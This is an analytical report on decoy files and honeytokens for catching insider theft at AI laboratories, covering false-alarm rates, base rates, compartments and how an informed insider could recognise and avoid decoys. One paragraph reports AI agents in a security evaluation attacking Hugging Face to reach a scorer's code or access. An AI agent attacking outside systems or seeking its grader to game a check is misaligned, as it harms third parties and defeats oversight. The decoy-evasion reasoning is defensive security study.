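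There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that planted decoys among working employees and measured who touched them. Older tests did not do this either. Ben Salem and Stolfo's user studies at Columbia concerned masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and the Tularosa study used professional red teamers rather than employees who might betray their employer.

### Evidence on real traitors

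Companies that sell decoys report successes outside the laboratory. According to Tracebit's *Detection scenarios*, the payments company Zepz detected "real insider-risk activity" within weeks of installing Tracebit's decoys, after its other security tools had missed it. This may well be true, and an experiment with volunteers cannot provide this kind of result. But insider risk can include carelessness, and a single success doesn't show how many thieves avoided the decoys.

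Even an honest company with complete records could not calculate what share of malicious insiders its decoys catch, because it doesn't know how many went undetected. Suppose its decoys expose three in five years. Those could be the only three, or they could be a tenth of the total if 27 others left with data unnoticed, and the company would have the same three alerts either way.

Past espionage cases offer a partial way around this, because investigators eventually learned what the spies had done. Maybury and colleagues examined Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency. All three left trails of suspicious computer activity, although two had passed polygraph tests. A well-placed decoy might have exposed them sooner, but all three also took steps to avoid detection or destroy evidence, and nobody can know whether they would have opened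 it.

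## Can staff who know the environment recognize a decoy?

Ames, Hanssen and Montes had worked for their agencies for years before investigators caught them. People with that much experience can probably recognize many decoys that would fool a stranger, often without accessing them. A thief who can do this with little effort can take the real material without triggering an alert.

### What inside knowledge supplies

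Every team has naming habits. If a group labels its training runs with a date and the initials of whoever started them, a file called "best_model_final" looks out of place. Staff also know the history of their projects, so a July plan to scale up a method the team dropped in March would puzzle them. They know who writes what, and would notice a design document signed by someone who was on leave that month. If unsure, they can ask a colleague.

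A fake checkpoint is especially hard to make convincing to staff who know the environment. Training a real one may take several people weeks, and the work leaves traces such as experiment log entries, bookings for computing time, messages about crashed runs, and charts in slides. A planted checkpoint has none of these unless someone forges them. This argument is based on how laboratories work, as there appears to be no published test of whether researchers can spot fake checkpoints.

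Bowen and colleagues devised a believability test that excludes knowledge of the environment. Their attacker must pick the authentic document "using only information intrinsic to" the two documents. A decoy could pass this test perfectly and still be obvious to anyone who knows that the project it describes never existed. Shabtai's participants, who struggled to tell generated profiles from real ones, likewise did not know the people described.

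In *Honeyquest*, Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) showed 47 people the kinds of screens an intruder might see, such as a list of files with a fake "keys.json" added. Participants marked what they would attack and what they suspected was a trap. The researchers did not grade them on telling decoys from real weaknesses, because this is often impossible without context. Someone on the team that owns the directory has that context and knows whether any of its programs ever used a file with that name.

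An organization could forge the missing traces, but each forgery adds another false record, and a thief can still ask the supposed author about the run. It could instead attach an alert to a real checkpoint that nobody uses any more. Its history is genuine, so people who know the project would not recognize it as a decoy from that knowledge. But honest researchers would have better reasons to open it than a fabricated one.

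### Levels of insider sophistication

Bowen and colleagues rank insiders in four levels. At the low level, the insider has little more than a first glance to go on. At the medium level, the insider can investigate and use outside evidence, for example by looking up whether the person named in a document's login exists. At the high level, the insider has the most sophisticated aids, such as supercomputers and informed people inside the organization. The fourth and highest level consists of highly privileged users, who may know about the decoys.

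A companion paper by Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues, *Designing Host and Network Sensors to Mitigate the Insider Threat*, goes further and describes the top group as "fully aware" of the decoys.

In a research organization, these levels depend on the file as well as the person, and they do not match seniority. Even a new researcher at an AI laboratory has access to supercomputers and informed colleagues, and so is at the high level for their own team's files. The same researcher may be at the low level for the work of a team they have never met.

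The Columbia experiments mostly tested people who knew little about the environment. In the experiment with lured outsiders, the decoys had names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card", and they were almost always among the first files that visitors read. Of 20 visitors in the first week, five set off an alarm. There were three attempts to use the Gmail logins, and one visitor changed an account's password. An employee might have wondered why a colleague kept a file called "stolen passwords". Some of the visitors were probably just curious, so five in 20 is not a detection rate for thieves.

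The companion paper describes another test, in which 14 students each spent 15 minutes searching an unfamiliar file system for anything they could use for financial gain. Software compared their searches with those of 34 students using their own computers and detected all the simulated intrusions. The researchers had expected a stranger to search more widely and with less focus than the owner. A traitor who already knows where the training recipe is can go straight to it and will pass few decoys, whether or not they could recognize one.

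### The value of a check

A simple model shows when a thief should bother to check. Suppose an insider finds an item that may be a decoy. Let q be the share of such items that are fake, G the insider's gain from taking a real one, and L the loss from taking a fake, which mostly means getting caught. The expected gain is (1 − q)G and the expected loss is qL, so acting pays if

(1 − q)G ≥ qL

This is the same as q ≤ G/(G + L).

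Now suppose the insider can check the item first, and that the check is always right and raises no alert. An insider who would have acted anyway avoids the expected loss, qL. One who would have stayed away can now take the item if it is real, which is worth (1 − q)G on average. In either case, the value of the check is the smaller of the two amounts:

min{(1 − q)G, qL}

With G = 10 and L = 90, the insider is just willing to act when a tenth of the items are fake:

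| Share of decoys, q | Expected gain, (1 − q)G | Expected loss, qL | Choice without a check | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.9 | take the item | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 4.5 | take the item | 4.5 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 9 | either | 9 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 27 | stay away | 7 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 45 | stay away | 5 |

A security team that wants to catch this insider would aim for a share of 10%. The insider is less likely to take a decoy if there are fewer of them, and an insider who cannot check takes nothing if there are more. But checking is also most useful to the insider at 10%. In 2026 the economist Joshua Gans concluded that the share of decoys that best tempts a thief also best rewards checking, so checking that takes little effort can stop decoys from raising alerts without reducing theft.

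Suppose the time and trouble of checking an item amount to a loss of 1 for the insider. Checking is then worthwhile if decoys make up between about 1% and 90% of the items. At 5%, an insider who doesn't check takes whatever they find, and one item in twenty sets off an alert. An insider who checks takes the same real items without setting off any alerts. At 30%, checking does more damage, because the decoys would have kept away an insider who couldn't check.

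Adding still more decoys is a poor solution because the value of a check falls slowly beyond the peak. More than half of the items would have to be fake before that value dropped below 5, and few laboratories could work with such a file system.

Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, found the same tipping point in a game between an attacker and the defender of a computer network. Their attacker gains 15 from a real system and loses 22 on a decoy, so the tipping point is 15/37, or about 40% decoys. The attacker attacks every system when the share of decoys is below that point and none when it is above. In their figures, the defender's result jumps from about −4 to about 0.6 at the tipping point, while the attacker's hardly changes. An engineer with a grudge might attack even above the tipping point, because, as Pawlick and Zhu warn, a malicious attacker might accept a small loss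 in order to inflict a large one.

Pawlick and Zhu also gave their attacker a check that makes mistakes, as real checks do. It detects 80% of disguised systems but wrongly suspects 50% of undisguised ones. When almost all systems are real, or decoys are very common, the check changes nothing because the attacker ignores it. When half the systems are decoys, the check leads an attacker who would otherwise have stayed away to attack, and the defender's result falls from 0.5 to about −2. But when 30% to 40% are decoys, the check helps the defender as well as the attacker, probably because the attacker would otherwise have attacked everything and now leaves alone the real systems that look suspicious.

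The same error rates can be put into the insider example. At a 10% share, an insider who takes only what passes the check gets half of the real items and a fifth of the fakes:

0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 90 = 2.7

A perfect check was worth 9. If the insider learned to detect every fake but still suspected half of the real items, the value would rise to 4.5. If they instead stopped suspecting real items but still missed a fifth of the fakes, it would rise to 7.2. In this example, recognizing real work is more useful than recognizing fakes, and it is what members of a research team do best. An engineer stealing a design they helped write doesn't need to check whether it is real.

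### Checking as ordinary work

An honest researcher who wants to use an old checkpoint as a baseline will look up the run in the experiment log, read the history of the code and ask whoever trained it whether it is any good. A thief can take the same steps, which require little effort and look like diligence. The thief may even have taken them months earlier, while still an honest employee. In the model, a check that takes so little effort is worth making even when decoys are rare.

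Some checks are risky for the insider. A colleague may remember being asked about a run that never took place, especially after an investigation starts. A masquerader faces a greater risk, because asking the account owner's colleagues for help could expose the intrusion.

A decoy works better when checking whether it is real triggers the alert. For example, the surest way to check a password is to try it. An account administrator may already know whether the password is real, but most researchers do not. A decoy document that raises an alert when opened won't catch a thief who can tell from the experiment log, without opening it, that it describes work nobody did.

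The register of decoys would be the best way to check whether a file is a decoy, so a thief who expects decoys has a reason to go after it first. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) analyzes a case in which AI agents sought similar information. The agents, which were in an OpenAI security evaluation, attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They could already produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, independent reviewers classified 97 as seeking the scorer's code, information about the scorer or direct access to it. The scorer OpenAI was running did not make the check they feared. Software agents are not employees, but a thief's belief about which files are decoys could similarly affect their behavior, even if it is wrong.

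### Why silent decoys do not show safety

A year without an alert could mean that nobody tried to steal anything, that the decoys deterred a thief, or that a thief recognized them and took the real files. Mehrani and colleagues make the same point about individuals in their model: a malicious insider may recognize and avoid decoys, so getting through the monitoring period undetected does not establish that someone is benign.

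A year without an alert is more reassuring when the decoys would catch a larger share of thieves. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain team includes a thief. A year without an alert lowers that chance to about 1% if the decoys would catch half of all such thieves, but only to 1.9% if they would catch one in twenty. The company usually doesn't know what share its decoys would catch, and one in twenty may be the closer figure for a team whose members know each other's work well.

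Decoys also don't stop an insider who recognizes them from taking the real files. *Game Petri Nets* (2026), a paper on modeling strategic systems, includes an example of this in which the attacker steals real data with a probability of three quarters despite the decoys. In that model, decoys make theft less rewarding, while blocking outgoing transfers makes it impossible but somewhat hinders legitimate users.

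### Thieves who do not check

The model assumes a patient thief who suspects that decoys exist, but many thieves may be neither patient nor suspicious. An engineer who resigns on Monday and loses access on Friday has little time to research each file, and someone who acts on impulse may never think of decoys.

A thief outside their own field is more like the Columbia visitors. A specialist in training data who browses the chip designers' directory does not know their naming habits or which of their projects are real, and asking might seem strange. Spies who collect whatever a foreign government requests may often be in this position, as may employees who have heard that another team has made a breakthrough.

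Checking files for decoys is slow when copying in bulk. At two minutes per file, a thief would need 333 hours to check 10,000 files. Without checking, a thief who copied 100 files at random from a collection with 1% decoys would take at least one decoy 63% of the time. A copied decoy helps only if the alert arrives in time for someone to act on it. A thief who is flying abroad that evening may expect to lose little by being detected the next morning, which makes L small and the thief willing to accept far more decoys.

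Doubt can slow a theft even when no alert follows. In the *Honeyquest* experiment, decoys reduced the risk that participants would find a real weakness by about 22% on average, apparently by drawing their attention away. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) adds that thieves expect to gain less from stolen material if they doubt it is genuine. A competitor offered a stolen training recipe might have to pay for a trial run before trusting it. Modest doubt may be enough to put off an opportunist. Against a determined adversary who will accept almost any expense or risk, the main benefits are delay and a chance to learn what they are after.

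Defenders can also make real files look like decoys. Landsborough and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers tend to avoid systems they suspect of being decoys, so false signs of a decoy can steer them away from real systems. A laboratory could disguise a valuable checkpoint this way. Outsiders might then leave it alone, as might honest newcomers who needed it for their work, but the researchers who trained it would know it was real.

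## How many false alarms does honest curiosity cause?

Honest staff could avoid decoys using the same knowledge that helps a thief avoid them, but they have little reason to be on their guard, and many of the files they open belong to teams whose work they do not know. No AI developer appears to have published how often its staff touch decoys, so the best measurements come from experiments with students.

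### Honest reasons for touching a decoy

Curiosity is the most obvious reason honest staff set off decoys. A researcher hears that another team got a good result and looks for the details. Others want something specific, such as an old model to use as a baseline. A new employee may read a project's whole directory in the first week because they don't yet know which files matter, and someone taking over a departing colleague's work may do the same.

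Software opens decoys too. A backup program copies every file it can reach, and a search tool reads every file to build its index. An AI assistant working under an employee's account may open a decoy while gathering material for an answer.

Honest people sometimes set off alerts even on fake credentials, which few have an innocent reason to use. *How do I detect an insider threat?*, a guide by the decoy vendor Tracebit, describes an engineer at one customer who triggered a fake secret while looking for real ones to get around a gap in the company's processes. The alert was a false alarm in that the engineer meant no harm, but it showed the company that the search had put its live systems at risk of a serious error. The security team responded with training.

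### Accidental contact on students' own computers

*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) describes two user studies that Malek Ben Salem and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University first published in 2011. In the first, 52 computer science students planted decoys, such as fake tax returns, medical records and receipts, on their own computers, then used the computers normally for about a week. Monitoring software raised an alert whenever a person or program read, copied or compressed a decoy. The researchers ignored alerts from the first hour, while the students were still arranging the files.

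| Decoys per computer | Students | Accidental touches | Touches per student | Touches per 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 13 | 6 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 13 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 13 | 24 | 1.85 | 4.6 |

Ben Salem concluded that false alarms grow faster than the number of decoys. The numbers are small, and one student in the last group accounted for nine of its 24 touches. Without that student, the group's rate would be 3.1 touches per 100 decoys, still the highest of the four but by a smaller margin.

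The number of accidental touches depended heavily on location. Among the 40 most popular places for decoys, only 15 produced any. The Downloads folder had the most, with nine, eight of them by one person. The My Music folder came second even though the students knew which files were fake, probably because media players scan it for new songs.

Students averaged less than one false alarm each per week, which Ben Salem called very encouraging. That is encouraging for someone who receives alerts about their own computer and can dismiss them at once, but it would be much less so for a security team watching 1,000 computers. With 20 decoys on each computer, as Ben Salem recommends, the same rate would produce about 460 false alarms a week.

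The study measured accidental openings and scanning programs, not curiosity about other people's files. The students chose decoy names they would recognize as fake. One used "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf" because he knew nobody named Sylvia. A colleague browsing his computer would not have had that clue. *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens* found that participants had difficulty telling generated records from real ones. But people use their own folders every day and may visit another team's directory only twice a year. The weekly rate on a shared research drive could therefore be higher or lower than on a student's laptop.

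### Strangers at a colleague's laptop

In the second study, 40 participants played masqueraders. Each read a story in which they faced bankruptcy and a colleague had gone to lunch, leaving an unlocked laptop that held bank passwords. They had about 15 minutes to search a laboratory computer with more than 100,000 files. Ben Salem had planted 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on it, with ten participants for each number.

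All 40 touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 17 did so in the first minute. If each participant had had a 10% chance of avoiding the decoys for ten minutes, the chance that none of them would manage it is

0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015

The result is therefore good evidence that decoys catch strangers who search a personal computer for money. Detection took 3.6 minutes on average with ten decoys and between 1.2 and 1.6 minutes with more. The two participants who took longest to detect had unusual strategies. One mostly wanted online banking information, and the other expected important files to be in the administrator's folders rather than the user's. Ben Salem concluded that decoys need to cover everywhere different thieves might look.

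The best place for a decoy was a desktop folder called "Important". Twenty-eight masqueraders touched the decoy there, while none of the students in the first study accidentally touched a decoy they had put in such a folder. Decoys in folders such as Windows, Cookies and Backup caused several false alarms and caught nobody. The "Important" folder worked so well because the owner knew what was in it. On a shared drive, a folder with that name would probably attract honest colleagues too.

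Ben Salem also compared participants with different motives. Three groups of ten had access to the colleague's laptop, which held 30 decoys. The first group had the bankruptcy story. The second had a broken computer and a client report to finish on a project they shared with the colleague. The third could use the laptop for anything they liked or leave it alone. The would-be thieves in the first group touched nine decoys on average, compared with close to zero in the second group and zero in the third.

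The third group may be the closest thing to a published measurement of curiosity, and its results suggest that honest people mostly leave decoys alone even when a colleague's laptop is open in front of them. But everyone knew that the researchers were monitoring them, and some participants may never have touched the laptop. The decoys were also of little use to an honest person, since a fake medical bill does not help anyone write a client report. A fake training recipe would look useful to almost any AI researcher. The group was also very small. Even if a quarter of honest people would touch a decoy in this situation, there would be about a one in eighteen chance that nobody in a group of ten did.

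Combining decoys with other evidence lowered the false alarm rate somewhat. Ben Salem built a program that learns how each person normally searches their own files and flags unusual searches. Checking its results against whether the person had also touched a decoy reduced the false positive rate from 1.12% to 0.77%.

Allure Security Technology, which Stolfo founded, later reported on a similar combination, using a week of data from 160 legitimate users. The combination had a 95% chance of detecting a malicious session within 15 minutes, with one false alarm per 40-hour work week. If that rate applies to each user, as seems likely, an organization with 1,000 staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a week. This might be acceptable if an alert only made the user retype a password, but no security team could investigate so many people.

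### Decoys in a foreign language

Students in the first study could ignore their decoys because they had planted them themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo (2012) proposed writing decoys in a language the organization does not use, to help honest staff ignore decoys that someone else had planted. Software translates the text but leaves company names, current topics or apparent login details in English to attract a thief. Honest staff should quickly see that the document has nothing to do with their work. A thief who cannot read it may copy the text to an outside translation service, which is better evidence of bad intent than opening the file.

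Voris and colleagues tested the translations but left a study of users for later, so the reduction in false alarms is a prediction. To see whether a thief could find the source of a translated text, they passed passages from five web articles through as many as five languages and back into English. A Google search for the first sentence no longer found two of the articles after a single translation, but it still found a third, about the Stuxnet computer worm, in the top ten results after five. A professor of Hebrew rated the intelligibility of passages translated into that language at about 5 out of 10, and at 4 after three translations.

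The prediction is plausible for an office where everyone works in one language. In an AI laboratory with an international staff, there may be few languages that nobody reads, and a researcher who finds an unexplained Polish document on an English-speaking project may open it because it is odd. A traitor would also notice that it is odd. Employees have less need to copy the text out than they did in 2012, because an approved AI assistant can now translate a document without sending it outside the company. Backup programs also read files regardless of their language.

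### Why most alerts can be false when honest contact is rare

Fidelis Security, which sells decoys, advertises "very low" false positive rates for its decoys, arguing that legitimate users have no reason to interact with them. It gives a rate of 7–15% for conventional tools but no figure for its own decoys. Tracebit also says accidental contact is infrequent, but concedes that "most triggers turn out to be benign curiosity rather than intent".

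Vendors can truthfully say that few honest employees touch decoys, but honest employees outnumber thieves by so much that they may still cause most of the alerts.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose an organization has 1,000 staff, of whom 2 are malicious and 998 are honest. If a malicious person has a yearly chance m of triggering a decoy and an honest person has a chance h, the share of flagged people who are malicious is about

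2m / (2m + 998h)

The result depends heavily on the trigger:

| Trigger | Chance for a malicious person, m | Chance for an honest person, h | Malicious people flagged per year | Honest people flagged per year | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the decoy | 50% | 3% | 1.0 | 29.9 | about 1 in 31 |
| Using it or copying it out | 30% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | about 3 in 8 |

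More tempting decoys would do little to improve the first row. Even if both malicious employees were certain to open one, only 1 in 16 flagged people would be malicious. Reducing the rate of honest contact from 3% to 1% instead would help more, raising the share to about 1 in 11. In a laboratory where people explore widely, the honest rate could be higher. At 10%, about 1 in 101 flagged people would be malicious.

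Adding decoys raises the number of honest people flagged. Suppose each decoy has a 0.5% chance per year of attracting any given honest employee. Six decoys would then produce roughly the 3% in the table. With 20, the share of honest staff who touch at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The 20 decoys would flag about 95 honest people. If they also caught both thieves, only about 1 in 49 of the people flagged would be malicious.

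### Two touches by the same person

An organization could ignore an account's first decoy touch and wait for more. In *Bait and Snitch*, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues suggested tightening security and investigating an account once its decoy touches pass a threshold.

This works well against random slips. If every honest employee had the same 0.5% chance of touching each of the 20 decoys, independently of the others, only four or five people in the example would touch two or more in a year.

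But some people are more curious than others. Suppose that 5% of honest staff explore widely and have a 10% chance of touching each decoy, while the rest never touch any. The average chance is still 0.5%, but about 30 honest people would touch two or more decoys. An investigator who assumed that touches were independent would expect only four or five such people, and might suspect the other 25 or so of theft when they were only reading other teams' work.

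The same mistake can greatly exaggerate the case against one person. In the first row of the table, a malicious employee is about 17 times as likely as an honest one to open a decoy. Suppose that honest employees who have opened one decoy are the curious ones, and are just as likely as a malicious employee to open another. A second opening then adds no evidence, and the chance of malice stays at about 3%. An investigator who treated the second opening as independent would multiply the odds by 17 again and put the chance at about 36%.

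Several touches may also have a single cause. One search can return three decoys, and one command can copy a directory that contains five. Voris, Jermyn and colleagues expected false alarms to rise when administrators put new decoys on people's computers, then fall as users got to know them. On a shared drive, a future thief could be one of those users and would also learn which files are decoys.

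A second alert is stronger evidence if curiosity does not easily explain it. Someone who opens three decoy documents may just read a lot, but most curious readers would not open one and then try the password in it.

### Triggers that require a deliberate act

An organization can apply this reasoning from the start and raise an alert only when someone uses a decoy or takes it out of the organization. Ben Salem considered opening a decoy enough to expose a masquerader. For an insider with legitimate access, opening a sensitive file does not necessarily show malicious intent, but taking the information out and using it does.

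In the example, the later trigger reduces the number of honest people flagged from about 30 a year to one, so a security team could investigate each case much more carefully. But it also catches fewer thieves. If the two malicious employees act separately, the chance of missing both in a given year rises from 25% to 49%. A thief who only reads or photographs a decoy will not set it off, and when it does go off, real files may already have gone.

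The organization also has to base the alert on an act that honest researchers seldom perform. Researchers routinely copy checkpoints into their own working directories, so the alert would have to trigger only when a checkpoint is copied outside the company. Even then, a laptop that automatically backs up to a personal cloud account could send the file out without its owner noticing. Trying a fake password is usually deliberate, but a deliberate act doesn't prove someone is a thief, since the engineer who went hunting for secrets also acted deliberately and wasn't one.

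False alarms from software are easier to remove. Ben Salem's monitor let the defender exclude chosen programs. Before the second study, Ben Salem also had the computer's search tools index all the decoys so that the tools would not set off alerts during the experiment. A company could exclude its own backup and indexing programs, but an administrator who controls the backup program could then use it to copy decoys and real files without raising an alert.

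### Decoys behind compartment boundaries

Compartments also make contact with a decoy more informative, but how much they help depends on how strictly the organization enforces them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow Dr. Chen, their imaginary researcher who needs to know how a training recipe depends on the data, through each of RAND's five security levels. The last column of this table adds a decoy among the training team's files:

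| Level | How Dr. Chen learns about the recipe | What it would mean if she opened the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the team's files. | Very little, because any employee may look there. |
| 2 | Her manager asks the team's leader, who shares a summary. | She may have ignored an informal rule, or someone may have given her access. |
| 3 | An authorized researcher writes a summary without the secret details and sends it through a logged channel. | She got past an enforced control, or someone set up the control wrongly. |
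| 4 | Two people approve the transfer between compartments, each of which has its own encryption keys. | Someone probably broke or misused a strong control. |
| 5 | Staff carry the summary between isolated facilities on removable media. | Someone defeated physical barriers or had help from inside. |

Suppose that level 3 controls reduce the share of honest staff who open a decoy from 3% to 0.3%, while each of the two malicious employees still has a 50% chance of opening one. About 1 in 4 flagged people would then be malicious, compared with 1 in 31 before. Keeping the 50% chance unchanged is optimistic, because a control that stops honest staff will also stop some malicious employees.

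Compartments help less if a thief already belongs to one. If one of the two malicious employees works on the project and only the other has to cross the boundary, about 1 in 7 of the outsiders flagged would be malicious. Curious project members would still trigger false alarms on a decoy inside the compartment.

Decoys may therefore be most useful at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, it would be more alarming if someone outside the compartment touched a decoy, but the barriers should also make this very rare, and most of the remaining risk would come from the compartment's own members.

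Research becomes harder with each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 2 to impose little burden, although it departs from the open sharing common at many organizations. At level 3, Dr. Chen has to rely on a summary by someone who may not know which details matter for her work. She cannot check it against the recipe or come across a useful result that the writer left out. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Staff at that level can belong to at most one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, which RAND considers particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

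The specialists RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether stronger security was worth the lost productivity and collaboration, though both sides generally accepted that the need for security was real and the losses were large. RAND leaves that judgment to each organization. Better decoy alerts alone would be a weak reason to accept such losses. The main benefit of compartments is that fewer people can take the recipe.

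Compartments can also cause false alarms. Staff who cannot get what they need through the official route may look for another, as the engineer at Tracebit's customer did. If an access request takes two weeks and a paper is due on Friday, a researcher may try a password found in an old configuration file. If the password is a decoy, the alert will look like an attempt to break into a closed project. Answering access requests quickly would remove much of the reason to try.

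## What does a decoy alert prove, and what should follow it?

A decoy alert shows that a particular account did a particular thing at a particular time. It doesn't show who was using the account, whether a person was using it at all, or why the action was taken. For example, a hurried researcher and a spy who try the same fake password set off the same alert. An organization needs other evidence on those three points before it can treat the action as misconduct.

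### Who acted

Matching computer activity to people can be difficult. In *elicit*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) described a system that looks for insiders who read things outside their duties. To build it, they recorded 284 days of traffic on a company's internal network and extracted more than 91 million events, such as reading a file or printing a document. Only 14.7% of the events included a login that identified the user, and 83% carried no identification at all. Some came from shared folders that anyone could open without logging in.

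The researchers then checked who had been active on the same machine shortly before and after each unidentified event. This let them assign 65% of those events to a person, and the assignments matched the judgment of two network engineers in 99 of 100 sampled cases. Most of the events they still could not assign came from 25 machines running automated processes.

A decoy that requires a login avoids some of this trouble, but activity logged under an employee's name may still come from a program. In this data, software often accounted for most of a user's apparent browsing, for instance by copying entries from a private calendar to a public one. The activity may also come from someone who has stolen the employee's password.

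### Why they acted

Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, tested whether a person's intent shows in how they handle information. They recruited 61 MITRE employees, including administrative, technical and managerial staff, and randomly assigned each an honest or a malicious role. Everyone had the same search task and the same backstory of money trouble. Those in the honest role were researching a topic for a prominent team and could earn a promotion. Those in the malicious role had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere, and the new employer wanted inside information about a sensitive contract.

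The researchers told everyone that the study was testing software against keystroke logging. They did not ask the honest group to avoid malicious behavior, because that would have given away the study's purpose. The person running the sessions did not know the hypotheses either. Participants had ten hours over seven days to do the task on a monitored laptop, and handed in their findings on a CD.

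The malicious participants ran more searches, downloaded as much as they could find and tended to keep whole documents. They delivered 375 megabytes on average, while the honest participants delivered 69 because they gathered less and spent time organizing and summarizing it. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and sometimes read pages through a search engine's stored copies, apparently to avoid the monitoring. They often reached detailed information through project sites and colleagues' shared folders instead of searching for it directly.

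A decoy on the subject might have attracted either group, since both were looking for the same material. The groups differed mainly in what they did with the documents afterward, so an investigator can learn more from the hours around an alert than from the alert itself. TaoSecurity's *Combat Insider Threats with Nontechnical Means* (2007) describes a real case that fits this pattern, in which DuPont caught a chemist who had begun opening an unusually large number of abstracts and full documents.

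The experiment is only a rough guide to research staff. The participants were acting, and the researchers removed a few who had guessed the purpose or not done the task properly. The published averages don't show how much individuals varied, so a few very large deliveries could account for much of the gap. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009) described the results as preliminary in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*. Honest researchers may also "grab and go" more than they did in 2009, since anyone who wants an AI assistant to summarize a directory has good reason to copy all of it.

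### Access outside a person's duties

ELICIT, the system that Maloof and Stephens built, uses 76 detectors instead of decoys. Each detects one kind of suspicious activity, such as searching for the word "proprietary", printing on a distant floor or taking many documents from people outside one's usual circle. The system works out that circle from a person's department, projects and email. It then combines the alerts into a score for the probability that the person is a malicious insider, using estimates from three experts on insider cases.

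To test ELICIT, a separate team acted out thefts based on public cases while the network was in normal use. An intermediary added the records of these thefts to the data, and the researchers tried to find the culprits. With a threshold of 0.5, ELICIT detected the culprits on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a detection rate of 0.84. It also flagged an average of 23 innocent users a day out of 1,548, a false-positive rate of 0.015.

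On a day when one insider is active, only about 1 in 28 flagged people would be that insider. Ranking people by score was more useful than flagging everyone above the threshold. The insider had the highest score on 12 of the 19 days and one of the two highest on 15, so an analyst who could examine only two people a day would have found most of the thefts.

ELICIT missed the theft that most resembles one from an AI developer. An actor took proprietary software from an internal repository on two days, and ELICIT ranked this person 149th and 238th. Its detectors were designed for documents, and none covered the repository's server.

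In ELICIT, administrative staff made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms. Their work involved a lot of activity across many departments. A researcher who looks for ideas in other teams' files would probably stand out in the same way.

It is unclear whether a researcher's duties can be defined at all. Maloof and Stephens had no list of what each person was allowed to read, so they inferred it from job descriptions, past behavior and the behavior of colleagues. If every research scientist at a laboratory reads widely, comparing them with colleagues will make wide reading look normal, even when a thief does it. Comparing people with their own past behavior will instead flag newcomers to a project, as Mitsubishi Electric's prototype probably would.

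Written rules may not help much. Pfleeger and Stolfo (2009), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, distinguished an organization's stated policy from the policy it enforces. They noted that most employers forbid personal use of their computers but tolerate some of it. A laboratory might likewise tell staff to read only what they need, while its managers praise people who know what every other team is doing. The laboratory could not then fairly discipline someone for reading about other teams' work.

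It is easier to list things that no research project requires. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The range of files covered by the employee's job does not determine whether that is misconduct. When an alert concerns reading within the company, even a vague idea of the person's duties is useful, because an analyst can then look at their projects and colleagues. Stephens called this knowledge of the organization a "home field advantage" in ASIS's *Keeping Insiders Out* (2009). Analysts using ELICIT could quickly clear people it had wrongly flagged.

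### Decoys aimed at a suspicion

A standing decoy sits in place for anyone to find. A targeted decoy tests a suspicion that the organization already has. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for 1,000 staff, but it starts from a stronger suspicion. If p is the chance that a person is malicious before the test, and m and h are again the chances that a malicious and an honest person touch the decoy, the chance of malice after contact is

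pm / (pm + (1 − p)h)

The first row below repeats the earlier example of opening a decoy, and the other two use new invented numbers:

| Decoy | p | m | h | Chance of malice after contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, open to all staff | 0.2% | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Targeted, on something an honest person would not look for | 20% | 50% | 1% | 93% |
| Targeted, on a subject the suspect already reads about | 20% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

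The last row describes the mistake a research organization is likely to make. If a researcher came under suspicion for reading widely, another tempting document mostly tests for the same habit again. A good targeted decoy tests for behavior that curiosity would not explain.

The payroll software company Rippling says it did this in 2025. According to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), an employee had searched for the name of its competitor Deel about 23 times a day for four months. FindLaw reports that Rippling had examined its search logs after a reporter came across its internal messages. The employee was Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin. According to The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole*, the complaint alleged that the channels he viewed had "no connection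 to his payroll operations job responsibilities". Few AI laboratories could make that claim about a researcher, because research can give someone a reason to view a wide range of data.

Rippling then created an empty channel called "d-defectors" in Slack, its internal messaging system. It mentioned the channel in a letter to Deel's chairman, Deel's head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer, implying that its messages would interest Deel. Rippling says O'Brien searched for the channel within hours, and that this proved Deel's top executives or its legal representatives were running the operation.

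If those facts are right, the search is much stronger evidence than an opened file. The channel had never been used, so an honest payroll manager had no reason to know its name. The obvious explanation is that someone who had seen the letter passed the name on, directly or indirectly, to O'Brien. But the search alone does not show who passed it on, whether anyone paid O'Brien or what else O'Brien had sent. Rippling could have narrowed down the source by giving each recipient a different channel name, as in a canary trap.

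O'Brien later gave further evidence in a sworn statement to the Irish High Court, saying that Deel's chief executive had suggested he become a spy for €5,000 a month and had told him which terms to search for (The Irish Times, *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm*, 2025).

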